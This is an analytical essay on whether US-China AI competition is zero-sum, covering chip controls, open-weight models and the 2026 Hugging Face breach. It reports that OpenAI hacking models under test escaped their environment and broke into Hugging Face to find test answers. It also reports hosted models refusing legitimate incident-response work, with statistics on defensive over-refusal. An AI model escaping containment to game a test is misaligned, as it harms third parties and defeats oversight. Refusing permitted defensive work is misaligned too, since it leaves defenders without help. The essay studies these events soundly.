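# Is the AI rivalry between the United States and China zero-sum? Shared security and the limits of cooperation

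## The two AI industries and what zero-sum means

The United States and China have the world's two leading AI industries, and both governments treat the technology as a source of national power. Since October 2022 Washington has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, and American officials speak openly of winning an AI race. Much of this policy assumes that the rivalry is zero-sum, meaning that any gain for China is a loss for America. Critics of that assumption gained a new example in July 2026, when Hugging Face, an American company that runs a popular website for sharing AI models, was investigating a break-in by models from the American developer OpenAI. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* that Hugging Face used a Chinese model because the leading American ones refused its requests. How far this episode generalises depends on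 distinctions that the public debate tends to blur.

### Zero-sum, mixed-motive and dependence

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains the other loses, so no outcome is better for both. In a poker game among friends, for example, the winnings and losses cancel out, so the players as a group can't end up richer however they play.

Most dealings between people are not zero-sum. The buyer of a used car wants a low price and the seller wants a high one, but both lose if they haggle until the sale falls through. Game theorists call such a situation mixed-motive because the two sides have some interests in common and others in conflict.

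Dependence between two countries means that models, software or decisions in one affect the security of the other. It can exist whether or not the countries are competing, just as a burst pipe in an upstairs flat ruins the ceiling below whether the neighbours are friends or opponents in a lawsuit.

### Three questions inside one

Whether the AI rivalry is zero-sum depends on whether the question is about commerce, military power, or safety from accidents and criminals.

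In commerce, a single contract is zero-sum between the bidders, since only one of them can win it. Trade as a whole is not zero-sum, because buyers and sellers can both gain. Until November 2026, for example, Nvidia could sell the H200, an American AI chip, to Chinese buyers. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) describes how the chips passed through the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia earned revenue, the buyers got computing power and the US Treasury received the tariff. The arrangement still infuriated China hawks in Washington, who objected on military rather than commercial grounds and wanted to starve Chinese laboratories of computing power.

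The zero-sum description fits military AI much better, because armies care about relative gains, and if both militaries improve by the same amount, neither has gained on the other. The fit is still imperfect, since both countries would lose a nuclear war that began with a malfunction. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that humans should always control nuclear weapons. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats that understanding as a foundation for further talks.

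Accidents and crime are furthest from zero-sum. A gang that uses an AI model to hold an American hospital to ransom harms Americans without benefiting China. Xiao and colleagues make the same point about biology, where AI might give small groups abilities that only advanced state laboratories once had, which would benefit neither government. But these threats are not fully separate from military rivalry. According to Axios, researchers at the security firm Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. A defence against criminals may also stop attacks by a state, and that state may object to it.

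People also disagree about whether the rivalry had to take its present form. In *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust*, Xiao (2026) writes that the relationship was "once not inherently zero-sum" and recalls a decade in which researchers from both countries met at the same conferences while companies competed and collaborated. Xiao, deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, attributes the change mainly to American policy, which came to define AI as a national security priority. Xiao says little about Chinese decisions, which an American hawk would want included.

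### Who runs the model

An AI model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that are set during training. The provider of a hosted model keeps this file on its own computers, and customers use the model over the internet under the provider's rules. Anyone can download the file for an open-weight model and run it on their own machines.

A model made in one country can run on computers in another. In July 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, examined GLM-5.2, the model in the Hugging Face case, which comes from the Beijing company Z.ai. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, without sending any queries to Z.ai. Using Z.ai's hosted version would have sent every prompt to computers that Z.ai controls. Running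 a model on servers the user controls keeps the user's data away from the developer, but it does not rule out a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour planted in the model that appears only when a particular trigger is present.

The choice also determines who controls a model after its release. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, explains that users of open weights get privacy and a tool that no provider can alter or withdraw. But the developer permanently loses the ability to monitor misuse, ban users or recall the model.

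Guardrails are the training and filters that make a model refuse requests its provider considers dangerous. Anyone who downloads the model gets the trained refusals with it, but not the filters, monitoring and account bans, which run on the provider's computers. Someone who has the weights can then remove the trained refusals with known techniques. The refusals can also be inconsistent before anyone tampers with them. GLM-5.2 refused most of the 30 openly malicious hacking requests CAISI gave it, but none of the ten longer tasks that involved building a working attack step by step.

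The apparent contradiction arises because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. To fix a software vulnerability, a defender has to find it, confirm that an attacker could use it (often by writing the attack) and then repair it. An attacker takes the same steps except the repair. After a break-in, investigators have to decode the intruder's commands and reconstruct what they did, which means giving a model the material that its filters are meant to catch. Because so many security tasks serve both uses, CAISI's testers wrote a malicious purpose into each of their 30 requests. Without a stated purpose, a filter often can't tell from the text of a request whether it comes from an attacker or a defender, so strict guardrails block some defenders and loose ones help some attackers.

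One way around the problem is a trusted access programme, which gives vetted users a model with stronger cyber abilities or fewer refusals. Chinese developers use such programmes too. Z.ai gave selected security partners early access to GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Axios reports that, by Z.ai's count, the company's models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system widely used on servers. Z.ai conceded that it would have no control over the model after publishing the weights.

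### The position in late 2026

The strongest hosted models are American and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses an index that allows comparison over time. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, led all public models with 368 points. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with 337. Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, led the American open-weight models with 323. Raschka measures each gap by how long ago a hosted model first reached the same score.

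Other measurements give different gaps. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many tests into one index, while CAISI and the British institute, UK AISI, run their own tests. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports a later test of Moonshot's model.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Ability | Level with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | Claude Fable 5.1 | 64 days when the weights came out, 93 days on 3 December |
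| Raschka | Amazon Ergo | General | Claude Fable 5 | 177 days on 3 December |
| Epoch AI | The leaders since January 2026 | General | Leading closed models | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | Earlier frontier models | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 4 to 7 months |
| UK AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber | Claude Mythos 5 | About 4 to 5 months |

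Part of the spread comes from the choice of test. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 75% and the American GPT-5.5 at 81%. On a programming test that CAISI keeps private so that developers cannot train on it, GLM-5.2 scored 42% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Public tests probably make the trailing developers look closer to the leaders than they are. All these figures also compare released models, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

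When the leading models improve quickly, a lag of a few months can still mean a wide gap in ability. In April 2026, two American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that the British institute had ever recorded. Three months later, British and American testers published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). By the autumn, Kimi K3.1 Pro had drawn level with Claude Mythos 5, an American model from June, on three simulated networks. The lag in months has therefore roughly held since the summer, while the hacking skill of models that anyone can download has risen a great deal.

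American hosted models are also not always ahead of Chinese ones. In October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth on a widely used index of general ability (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*), passing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra among others (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Kimi K3.1 Pro was still a hosted model at the time, and Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

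Chinese companies have reached this position with fewer advanced chips. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, argues that openness helps explain how. Most Chinese laboratories publish their weights and charge far less than foreign competitors, so more people adopt the models, which leads to improvements and then further adoption. By March 2026 developers had built over 100,000 variants on Alibaba's Qwen models alone. As an example of the price gap, UK AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at advertised rates. American critics attribute part of the progress to distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs to copy its abilities.

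The chip controls remain, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tightened them in November 2026. Its new rule closes a gap that BIS (2026) describes as remote access, in which a Chinese company that could not import a chip could rent time on one in a third country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) adds that sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil need new licences because the department sees a high risk of diversion there.

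In the same week, Nvidia announced that it would stop selling H200s to China, although Washington had allowed the sales (*Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Sales had been low anyway, partly because of Beijing. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent only in August, under Chinese import licences as well as American export licences, when domestic chips had already taken most of the Chinese market.

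### Using a product and cooperating with a government

Because Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.2, Hugging Face could use the model and CAISI could test it without permission from Z.ai or anyone else in Beijing. Using a rival's product this way requires neither goodwill nor an agreement between governments. A downloaded copy can be kept indefinitely, but a Chinese company or the Chinese government could decide to stop publishing newer models.

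Cooperation between governments, unlike downloading a model, requires both sides to consent, and to renew that consent whenever one of them must act. Xiao proposes exchanges of information about AI failures, baseline safety principles for high-risk uses and communication channels for a crisis. Each is useful only to the extent that the other government is willing to report honestly or pick up the phone. The two heads of state agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, which is a beginning of this kind of cooperation.

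The United States and China can depend on each other for security even if their governments don't cooperate. If a Chinese model finds a flaw in Linux and the maintainers repair it, servers in both countries become safer, but if a criminal finds it first, they are all at risk. This doesn't mean the governments ought to cooperate. They could work together on repairs, but each could also reduce its exposure to the other, and many in Washington would prefer to do that by keeping Chinese models out of American systems.

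There are three competing positions on what to do. Some people see American and Chinese AI security as linked, and argue that counting every Chinese gain as an American loss will leave Americans less safe. Others put rivalry first. They argue that AI will decide which country leads in military and economic power, and that the United States should protect its advantage even where an exchange would benefit both countries. Advocates of narrow cooperation, including Xiao, expect the two countries to compete over most of the field, but want them to work together on a few dangers that neither can manage alone, without waiting until they trust each other.

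## The view that American and Chinese AI security are linked

People who see American and Chinese AI security as linked argue that Americans can be safer because Chinese models exist. Their main evidence is the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, but it supports a narrower claim than most commentators have made about it.

### The break-in and the response

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype. It had reduced the models' usual refusals so that the test, called ExploitGym, would show their full ability. The models escaped the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. OpenAI (2026) concluded from the evidence that they were only trying to find a solution to the test.

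The intrusion lasted from 9 to 13 July, according to the timeline in Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that the models were its own. According to Willison (2026), *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials (the passwords and keys that give access to a computer system) and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

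Hugging Face already used a language model to separate real security signals from daily noise, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Several signals that fitted together alerted the company to the intrusion, but by then the intruder had spent a weekend moving through its internal systems. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day of the week.

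Staff then closed the flaws the intruder had used to get in, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the compromised servers. In an article for SANS, a security training organisation, Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote an industry post-mortem on the attack, says the company rebuilt roughly a third of its infrastructure. Stray code from the benchmark looked just like rootkits, programs that hide an intruder's presence, so starting afresh was safer than trying to tell them apart.

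Hugging Face also had to use a log of more than 17,000 recorded events to find out what the intruder had done. Forlini reports that most of the actions had failed, and the investigators had to pick out the ones that had worked from the dead ends and false leads.

They first gave the log to leading hosted models. The log was full of real attack commands and malicious code, so the providers' guardrails blocked the requests. Hugging Face later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable and wrote that they "refused a large part of that work", which suggests the models did some of it.

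The team switched to GLM-5.2. AI agents built on the model went through the whole log, put the events in order, collected traces that could reveal the same intruder elsewhere, listed the credentials the intruder had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face estimates that this took hours instead of the usual days. Because the team ran the model on its own machines, neither the attack data nor the stolen credentials left the company's systems.

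The time saved is an estimate of what AI analysis adds to an investigation. Hugging Face did not compare GLM-5.2 with any other model that would have accepted the task, so its figures don't measure how much GLM-5.2 in particular contributed.

The intruder reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with the public models on its site.

### What GLM-5.2 contributed

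Several news reports credited GLM-5.2 with ending the attack. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, and Wei's *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed* (2026) both made the claim in their headlines. An earlier *Fortune* article, Forlini's *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (2026), reported that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack.

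Hugging Face mentions GLM-5.2 only in connection with the forensic analysis and does not credit it with detecting or stopping the intrusion. Hugging Face's monitoring system detected the intrusion, but the company's disclosure does not name the model inside that system. OpenAI wrote that Hugging Face's "security team and agents" stopped the intrusion, so AI agents may have helped with that too. The Reuters story and Wei's article describe GLM-5.2's work more accurately in their text than in their headlines. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) also distinguished the detection from the later analysis.

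The analysis may still have helped the recovery, since staff can use a list of the credentials an intruder has touched to identify which ones to replace. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, lists AI-assisted reconstruction among the measures that worked, along with replacing credentials en masse and using servers that can be rebuilt from clean copies. Without GLM-5.2, Hugging Face would probably still have expelled the intruder, but would have taken longer to learn how far the intruder had got.

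### Sherman's argument

Two days after OpenAI's admission, Justin Sherman (2026) used the case to make a general argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*. He starts from the premises that the American models Hugging Face tried first did not do the job, and that a Chinese open-weight model was available and did.

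Sherman opposes a US ban on Chinese models. Supporters of a ban argue that these models could contain backdoors and that they undercut American developers, and Sherman concedes both points. But under a ban, he argues, Hugging Face would have had only the American models that had already refused its requests. Washington would have kept an American company from defending its own networks and signalled to hackers everywhere, including those in China, that American companies were working without the best tools. Sherman concludes that a zero-sum view of the two countries' AI ties is "reductive" and may even harm American security.

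He is open to restrictions because he accepts that some Chinese components may carry unacceptable risks, and he regards the Chinese government's use of AI for hacking and combat drones as a serious threat. But he rejects sorting models into good and bad by country of origin. He wants officials to test what a given model would do for American defenders in a given situation, drawing on the experience of people who do security work.

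Sherman concedes that a Chinese model might contain a backdoor, which weakens his argument more than he acknowledges. The case for a ban then depends on whether the likely harm from backdoors is greater than the harm of going without the model, and he estimates neither. One successful use of the model can't settle the question, because a backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears.

Sherman's weakest claim is that a ban would have left Hugging Face with only the models that refused. A ban on Chinese models would not affect American open-weight models or stop a company from joining a trusted access programme for the hosted ones. The loss from a ban is therefore the difference between GLM-5.2 and the best remaining option, which Sherman doesn't discuss. He also overstates what was at stake by writing that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to detect the breach as well as to respond to it.

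### Other conclusions and the interests behind them

Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, took the case as proof that defenders need open models. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he told *Fortune*. His business depends on such models, and he had already spoken out against American restrictions on them. On X, he also called for all defenders to have more powerful models "without restrictions".

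His company's formal disclosure was more careful. "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," Hugging Face wrote, adding that it was sharing its experience with the providers concerned. The caution is justified because, as Reuters notes, attackers in recent break-ins tricked AI models by passing off their requests as legitimate defence work. A provider that relaxes its filters for anyone who claims to be a defender will therefore help some criminals. The attack on Hugging Face is also an awkward example for opponents of guardrails, since OpenAI's models carried it out with their refusals reduced and the usual filters switched off.

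Andrew Ng (2026), in *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, also argues for open models, but his argument hardly depends on the fact that GLM-5.2 is Chinese. Ng, a prominent AI teacher who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, accepts that models should refuse clearly criminal requests. But he thinks the case shows that open models make cyber defence easier, and he accuses makers of closed models of spreading fear to hold back their competitors through regulation. His letter is a campaigning piece that ends with an appeal to defend open-weight models. He also approvingly quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, who took the case as a reason to loosen the guardrails on American models so that they can compete with Chinese ones.

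In China, commentators used the case to argue for openness and cooperation. Chen, Tao and Chen (2026) interviewed two of them for *Chinese open-source model helps US system rein in rogue agent*, an article in the *Global Times*, a state newspaper. Chen Jing, of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, said that the refusals exposed structural flaws in America's closed approach. Liu Dian, of Fudan University in Shanghai, called for the two countries to monitor risks and respond to attacks together. Wei, a former correspondent for China's state broadcaster, also wants nations to cooperate on governing AI.

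The Chinese government has a stake in this reading because the government presents open models as an alternative to American technology, and reports in July said Washington was considering a ban on Chinese models. The case is also at best weak evidence that the two governments must work together. GLM-5.2, whose weights a Chinese company had published, helped Hugging Face, the American victim, while the governments were at odds, and Hugging Face used it without cooperating with anyone in China.

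Security practitioners drew a more practical lesson, which Hugging Face had also suggested, that defenders should choose and test a model that runs on their own machines before an attack comes. Mari DeGrazia, who teaches a SANS course on using such models in investigations, endorses this in *When Frontier Models Say No*. She adds that hosted models are usually the best in their class and that investigators should keep using them where they work. Cisco Talos, the research arm of a company that sells security products, argues in *The safety penalty* that the central issue is who controls the safeguards. It wants each organisation to set its own limits on the AI it uses for defence. Organisations can follow all of these recommendations without using a Chinese model.

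### How common such refusals are

One break-in shows that guardrails can obstruct a defender, but not how often they do. In The Batch's *Opus Outshines Even Fable, Inside the Hugging Face Hack*, Ng writes that his own team recently had a similar experience.

Better evidence comes from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) collected 2,390 requests that the students had written while under attack. All were legitimate, but three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them. The refusal rate was 18.9% for incident response and 34.3% for malware analysis.

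The models refused no requests for log analysis, the task Hugging Face had set, probably because ordinary logs contain little that resembles an attack. Hugging Face's log, by contrast, recorded an entire attack. Words such as "exploit" and "payload" raised the refusal rate from 11.2% to 30.5%.

The models refused 21.8% of requests that said the work was authorised, compared with 11.6% of those that did not. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove this claim, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat claims of permission as a trick, because attackers often make them. If so, an investigator at Hugging Face could not have solved the problem by explaining who they were.

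The three models are all American, but their refusal rates varied about threefold. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of the requests and OpenAI's GPT-4o refused 10.2%. Llama 3.3, an open-weight model from Meta, refused the fewest, at 6.6%. The researchers tested no Chinese model, and their percentages are a poor guide to the models of 2026, which are better at hacking and have different safeguards. According to Reuters, for example, Anthropic's Fable 5 routes cybersecurity questions to an older model.

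A month before the break-in, American practitioners had complained about losing access to AI models. In June the Trump administration used export controls to block the distribution of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after reports that users could get around Fable's guardrails on hacking. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the block, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). Alex Stamos, the former Facebook security chief who organised the letter, said the government had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". The episode gave American developers a reason to refuse requests when in doubt, though there is no evidence that it caused the refusals Hugging Face met in July.

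### Whether an American model would have served

Hugging Face could have run an American open-weight model in-house, as it did with GLM-5.2. The company did not mention trying one in its disclosure, so it is unclear whether any was good enough.

The best candidate in July was probably Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra. It scored 48 points on Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra becomes the smartest open US model*. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 54, and Claude Opus 4.8, then the strongest hosted model, scored 61. *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big* reports that GLM-5.2 also ranked above Nemotron. The next American open-weight models, Google's Gemma 4 31B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, scored only 39 and 33. The American startup Thinking Machines released an open-weight model the same week as Hugging Face's disclosure (Axios' *AI race splits in two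 as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026), probably too late to help.

General ability is only a rough guide to how well a model investigates a break-in. Cadet, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested that skill more directly in *Retrieval-Augmented LLMs for Security Incident Analysis*. Their system searches the logs for suspicious patterns, condenses what it finds, and gives the relevant parts to a language model, along with questions such as which computers the attacker infected. The researchers measured recall, the share of the correct answers that a model found, across 17 malware cases.

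| Model | Origin | How the researchers ran it | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | American | Hosted | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3 | Chinese | Hosted | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | American | Locally | 81% |
| Cisco Foundation-Sec-8B | American | Locally | 71% |

Llama 3.1, an American model from 2024 running on local machines, found four-fifths of the answers. Claude came first, so its guardrails can't have hindered it much, perhaps because the system sent it condensed findings and little raw attack code. A hosted model may therefore be more useful to an investigator who prepares the evidence first. That preparation takes time, and Cadet and colleagues had to write search queries for each type of attack.

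Llama did much worse in another evaluation. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on tasks that included reconstructing attacks from records of network traffic. The largest Llama 3.1 model scored about 32% on the easy versions, while the best Claude and GPT models scored above 80%. Every Llama 3.1 model scored below 20% on the complex versions. Filtering may explain part of the contrast with the 81% in the table. When Cadet and colleagues removed the retrieval step from their system, it missed all of the attackers' infrastructure because the logs were too long for the models to take in.

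*SLS-Bench* (Iakovlev, Spanring and Flechl, 2026), a set of 90 tests from the software company Dynatrace, is the closest in scale to Hugging Face's task. Each model had to read logs averaging 56,000 lines and explain what had gone wrong, in what order and why. Leading hosted models wrote useful summaries, and open-weight models did much worse. The best open-weight model tested was GLM-5, an earlier model from Z.ai, ahead of Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The logs are synthetic and describe technical failures, so the tests measure how well a model reads a long log but not whether it would refuse to read one full of attack code.

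An American open-weight model would probably have done a useful part of Hugging Face's reconstruction, but with more mistakes for people to catch. GLM-5.2 was the better tool, which matters to a company in the middle of an incident. But it had that advantage because Chinese laboratories were publishing the strongest open weights that summer, and an equally capable model from Nvidia or Meta would have served just as well.

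The other option was a trusted access programme, but OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. Anthropic also has one, and an earlier version of its terms, in *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, covered Opus and Sonnet models. Under those terms, membership could have helped Hugging Face with Opus but not with Fable.

Anthropic expanded the scheme in October 2026. The current terms, set out in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, permit uses including incident response and malware analysis. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for this level of access within two days, but warns that approved users may still have some requests refused. Members must also let Anthropic retain their data, though some organisations are exempt.

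Even under these newer terms, a company that applied during an attack might have waited longer for an answer than Hugging Face needed for the whole analysis. It would also normally have had to leave attack data, including any stolen credentials, with Anthropic. Lee writes, "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." But with approval before the attack, Hugging Face could probably have done much of the work with Opus, which was more capable than GLM-5.2 on most measures.

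For most companies, prior approval may also be the more realistic option. Cisco Talos points out that Hugging Face hosts open-weight models as its business and had the skill to switch at short notice, which few organisations could do. Even so, Cisco Talos believes the switch delayed the response, though it doesn't estimate by how much. A hospital without its own AI servers would have gained little in July from being able to download GLM-5.2 for free. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Robert W. Baird, told Reuters that American developers should rethink who gets access to which abilities instead of removing their guardrails.

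### Which way the dependence runs

Hugging Face and Z.ai both gained from the episode. Hugging Face got its analysis, and Z.ai, which had raised about $4 billion in a share sale earlier that month, got an endorsement from one of the best-known companies in AI. This refutes the claim that every Chinese gain is an American loss, but China's progress in AI could still harm the United States on balance through its military or economic effects.

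Sherman's title refers to interdependence, but this episode shows only an American company relying on a Chinese model, not a Chinese organisation relying on an American one for its security. Hugging Face does create a link in the other direction, because Chinese laboratories distribute their models on its site. Chen and colleagues cite company figures according to which Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads over the past year. If the intruder had altered the public files, people who downloaded a Chinese model could have received a corrupted copy because of an accident in an American laboratory.

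The United States can already reduce its side of this dependence more easily than it could in July. Anthropic's programme now explicitly covers the kind of work its models refused, and Amazon's Ergo gives defenders a stronger American open-weight model than any available that summer. Someone who distrusts China could accept every fact of the Hugging Face case and conclude that the United States should publish better open models and vet more defenders in advance. Sherman's objection would still apply to a ban imposed before those substitutes were good enough and widely in place. Under such a ban, some companies would discover what they had lost only during an attack.

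## The view that rivalry comes first

Many American officials agree that American companies now rely on Chinese models, and they want to end that reliance. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary on 29 July 2026, Tom Cotton, the Republican who chairs the Senate Intelligence Committee, set out the broader aim of having customers worldwide build on American models, "where we can set standards, norms, and dependencies" (Cotton, 2026).

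People who hold this view make four main arguments. First, relying on a rival's models gives the rival leverage. Second, cheap Chinese models take customers from the American companies that fund research on the most advanced systems. Third, spies and armies use AI, so a stronger Chinese AI industry makes China a more dangerous adversary. Fourth, talks tend to hold back the more open country while the other carries on.

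### Leverage over American companies

The Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the leverage argument in a joint report of 20 November 2026 (House Homeland Security Committee 2026). They compared Chinese models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned in 2012 that this equipment threatened American networks, but small rural carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, since anyone can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product without disclosing its origin.

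Their investigation covered three American companies, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) summarises the findings. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for customer support. One version handles about 80,000 guest and host interactions a day, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, built its flagship model on a model from Moonshot, and the public found out only when an independent developer recognised it. DoorDash, the food delivery company, had used 25 families of Chinese models, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

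Estimates of wider adoption are rougher. Cotton writes that nearly 80% of American startups build applications on Chinese models, citing Luong's paper for the US-China commission. That figure doesn't measure how much each startup's product depends on the model. The chairmen repeat the 41% Chinese share of downloads from Hugging Face, but people all over the world download from the site. In October the three most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were Chinese, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*. These figures show that Chinese models are popular, but it would take more evidence to show that their popularity gives China leverage.

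Any leverage would come from withholding later versions. Sam Bresnick, a Georgetown University researcher quoted in *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry ‘unpredictable’ governance* (Gioino, 2026), warns that a company could build its software around Chinese models, expecting them to keep improving, and "wake up one day" to find that China had stopped the updates. Developers can also change their terms. The House Homeland Security Committee report notes that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. It also quotes researchers at a Chinese state academy who described the strategy as cheap exports combined with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding".

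The committees' own evidence suggests that this leverage is weaker than the Huawei comparison implies. DoorDash told them that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. According to Bot Mutiny, neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer or kept a commercial agreement with one, so Beijing had no contract to cancel.

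If a company stopped getting updates, its losses would depend on what it could switch to. The chairmen concede that the United States had no competitive open-weight alternative at the price customers wanted, and that the best American model in a recent ranking came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. Amazon's release of Ergo eleven days after their report narrows the gap but does not close it.

American models can also become unavailable. In August, five Democratic senators complained about the June order that had forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline worldwide, and warned that such surprises would push customers towards Chinese suppliers. Bresnick told Gioino that price matters more, but Washington's unpredictability makes the problem worse. So far, American companies have lost access to leading models because of their own government, not Beijing.

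### Distillation and the money for research

An American laboratory has to recover the high cost of training a leading model from its customers. If a Chinese company can copy much of that model cheaply and give away the weights, some of those customers leave and the laboratory has less to spend on the next model. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a version of this argument in a memo of 23 April 2026. According to ASIS International's summary, he warned that distillation lets foreign companies release products that seem comparable on selected tests at a fraction of the cost, and that this undermines the American market.

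American providers prohibit distillation in their terms and restrict access from China, so the companies involved have to hide who they are. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), published in September by the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, describes their methods. Chinese companies share premium subscriptions among teams of developers and buy access through proxies known as "transfer stations". When a provider blocks one route, their software switches to another. They also check the answers for signs that the provider has set up a defence.

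The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai have extracted billions of tokens (the small units of text that models process) since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". According to The Next Web, Anthropic had already accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of creating 24,000 fraudulent accounts and holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In July Kratsios added that Moonshot had used outputs from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

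Whether this is theft is less clear than American officials suggest. Fortune (2026) reports that legal experts see a grey area. Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, finds it ironic that AI companies claim fair-use rights to train on public data but forbid others to train on their outputs. SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026), which quotes him, also notes that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.5 billion after a judge ruled that it had illegally downloaded millions of copyrighted books. Kratsios himself calls legitimate distillation vital to open innovation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China*, the administration objects to large-scale copying through fake accounts, evasive access or broken terms of use. That line is workable, because a company that runs thousands of fake accounts almost certainly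 knows it doesn't have permission.

It is also unclear how much distillation has contributed to Chinese models. The agencies call it the core of these companies' strategy, but we can't infer from the number of tokens taken how much ability the companies gained. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which favours sanctions and was written after the April memo, admits that the public record did not yet show how central distillation was to any one laboratory. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had copied his company's. If the agencies are right, though, the Chinese laboratories depend on American progress and would find it hard to overtake the United States by copying alone.

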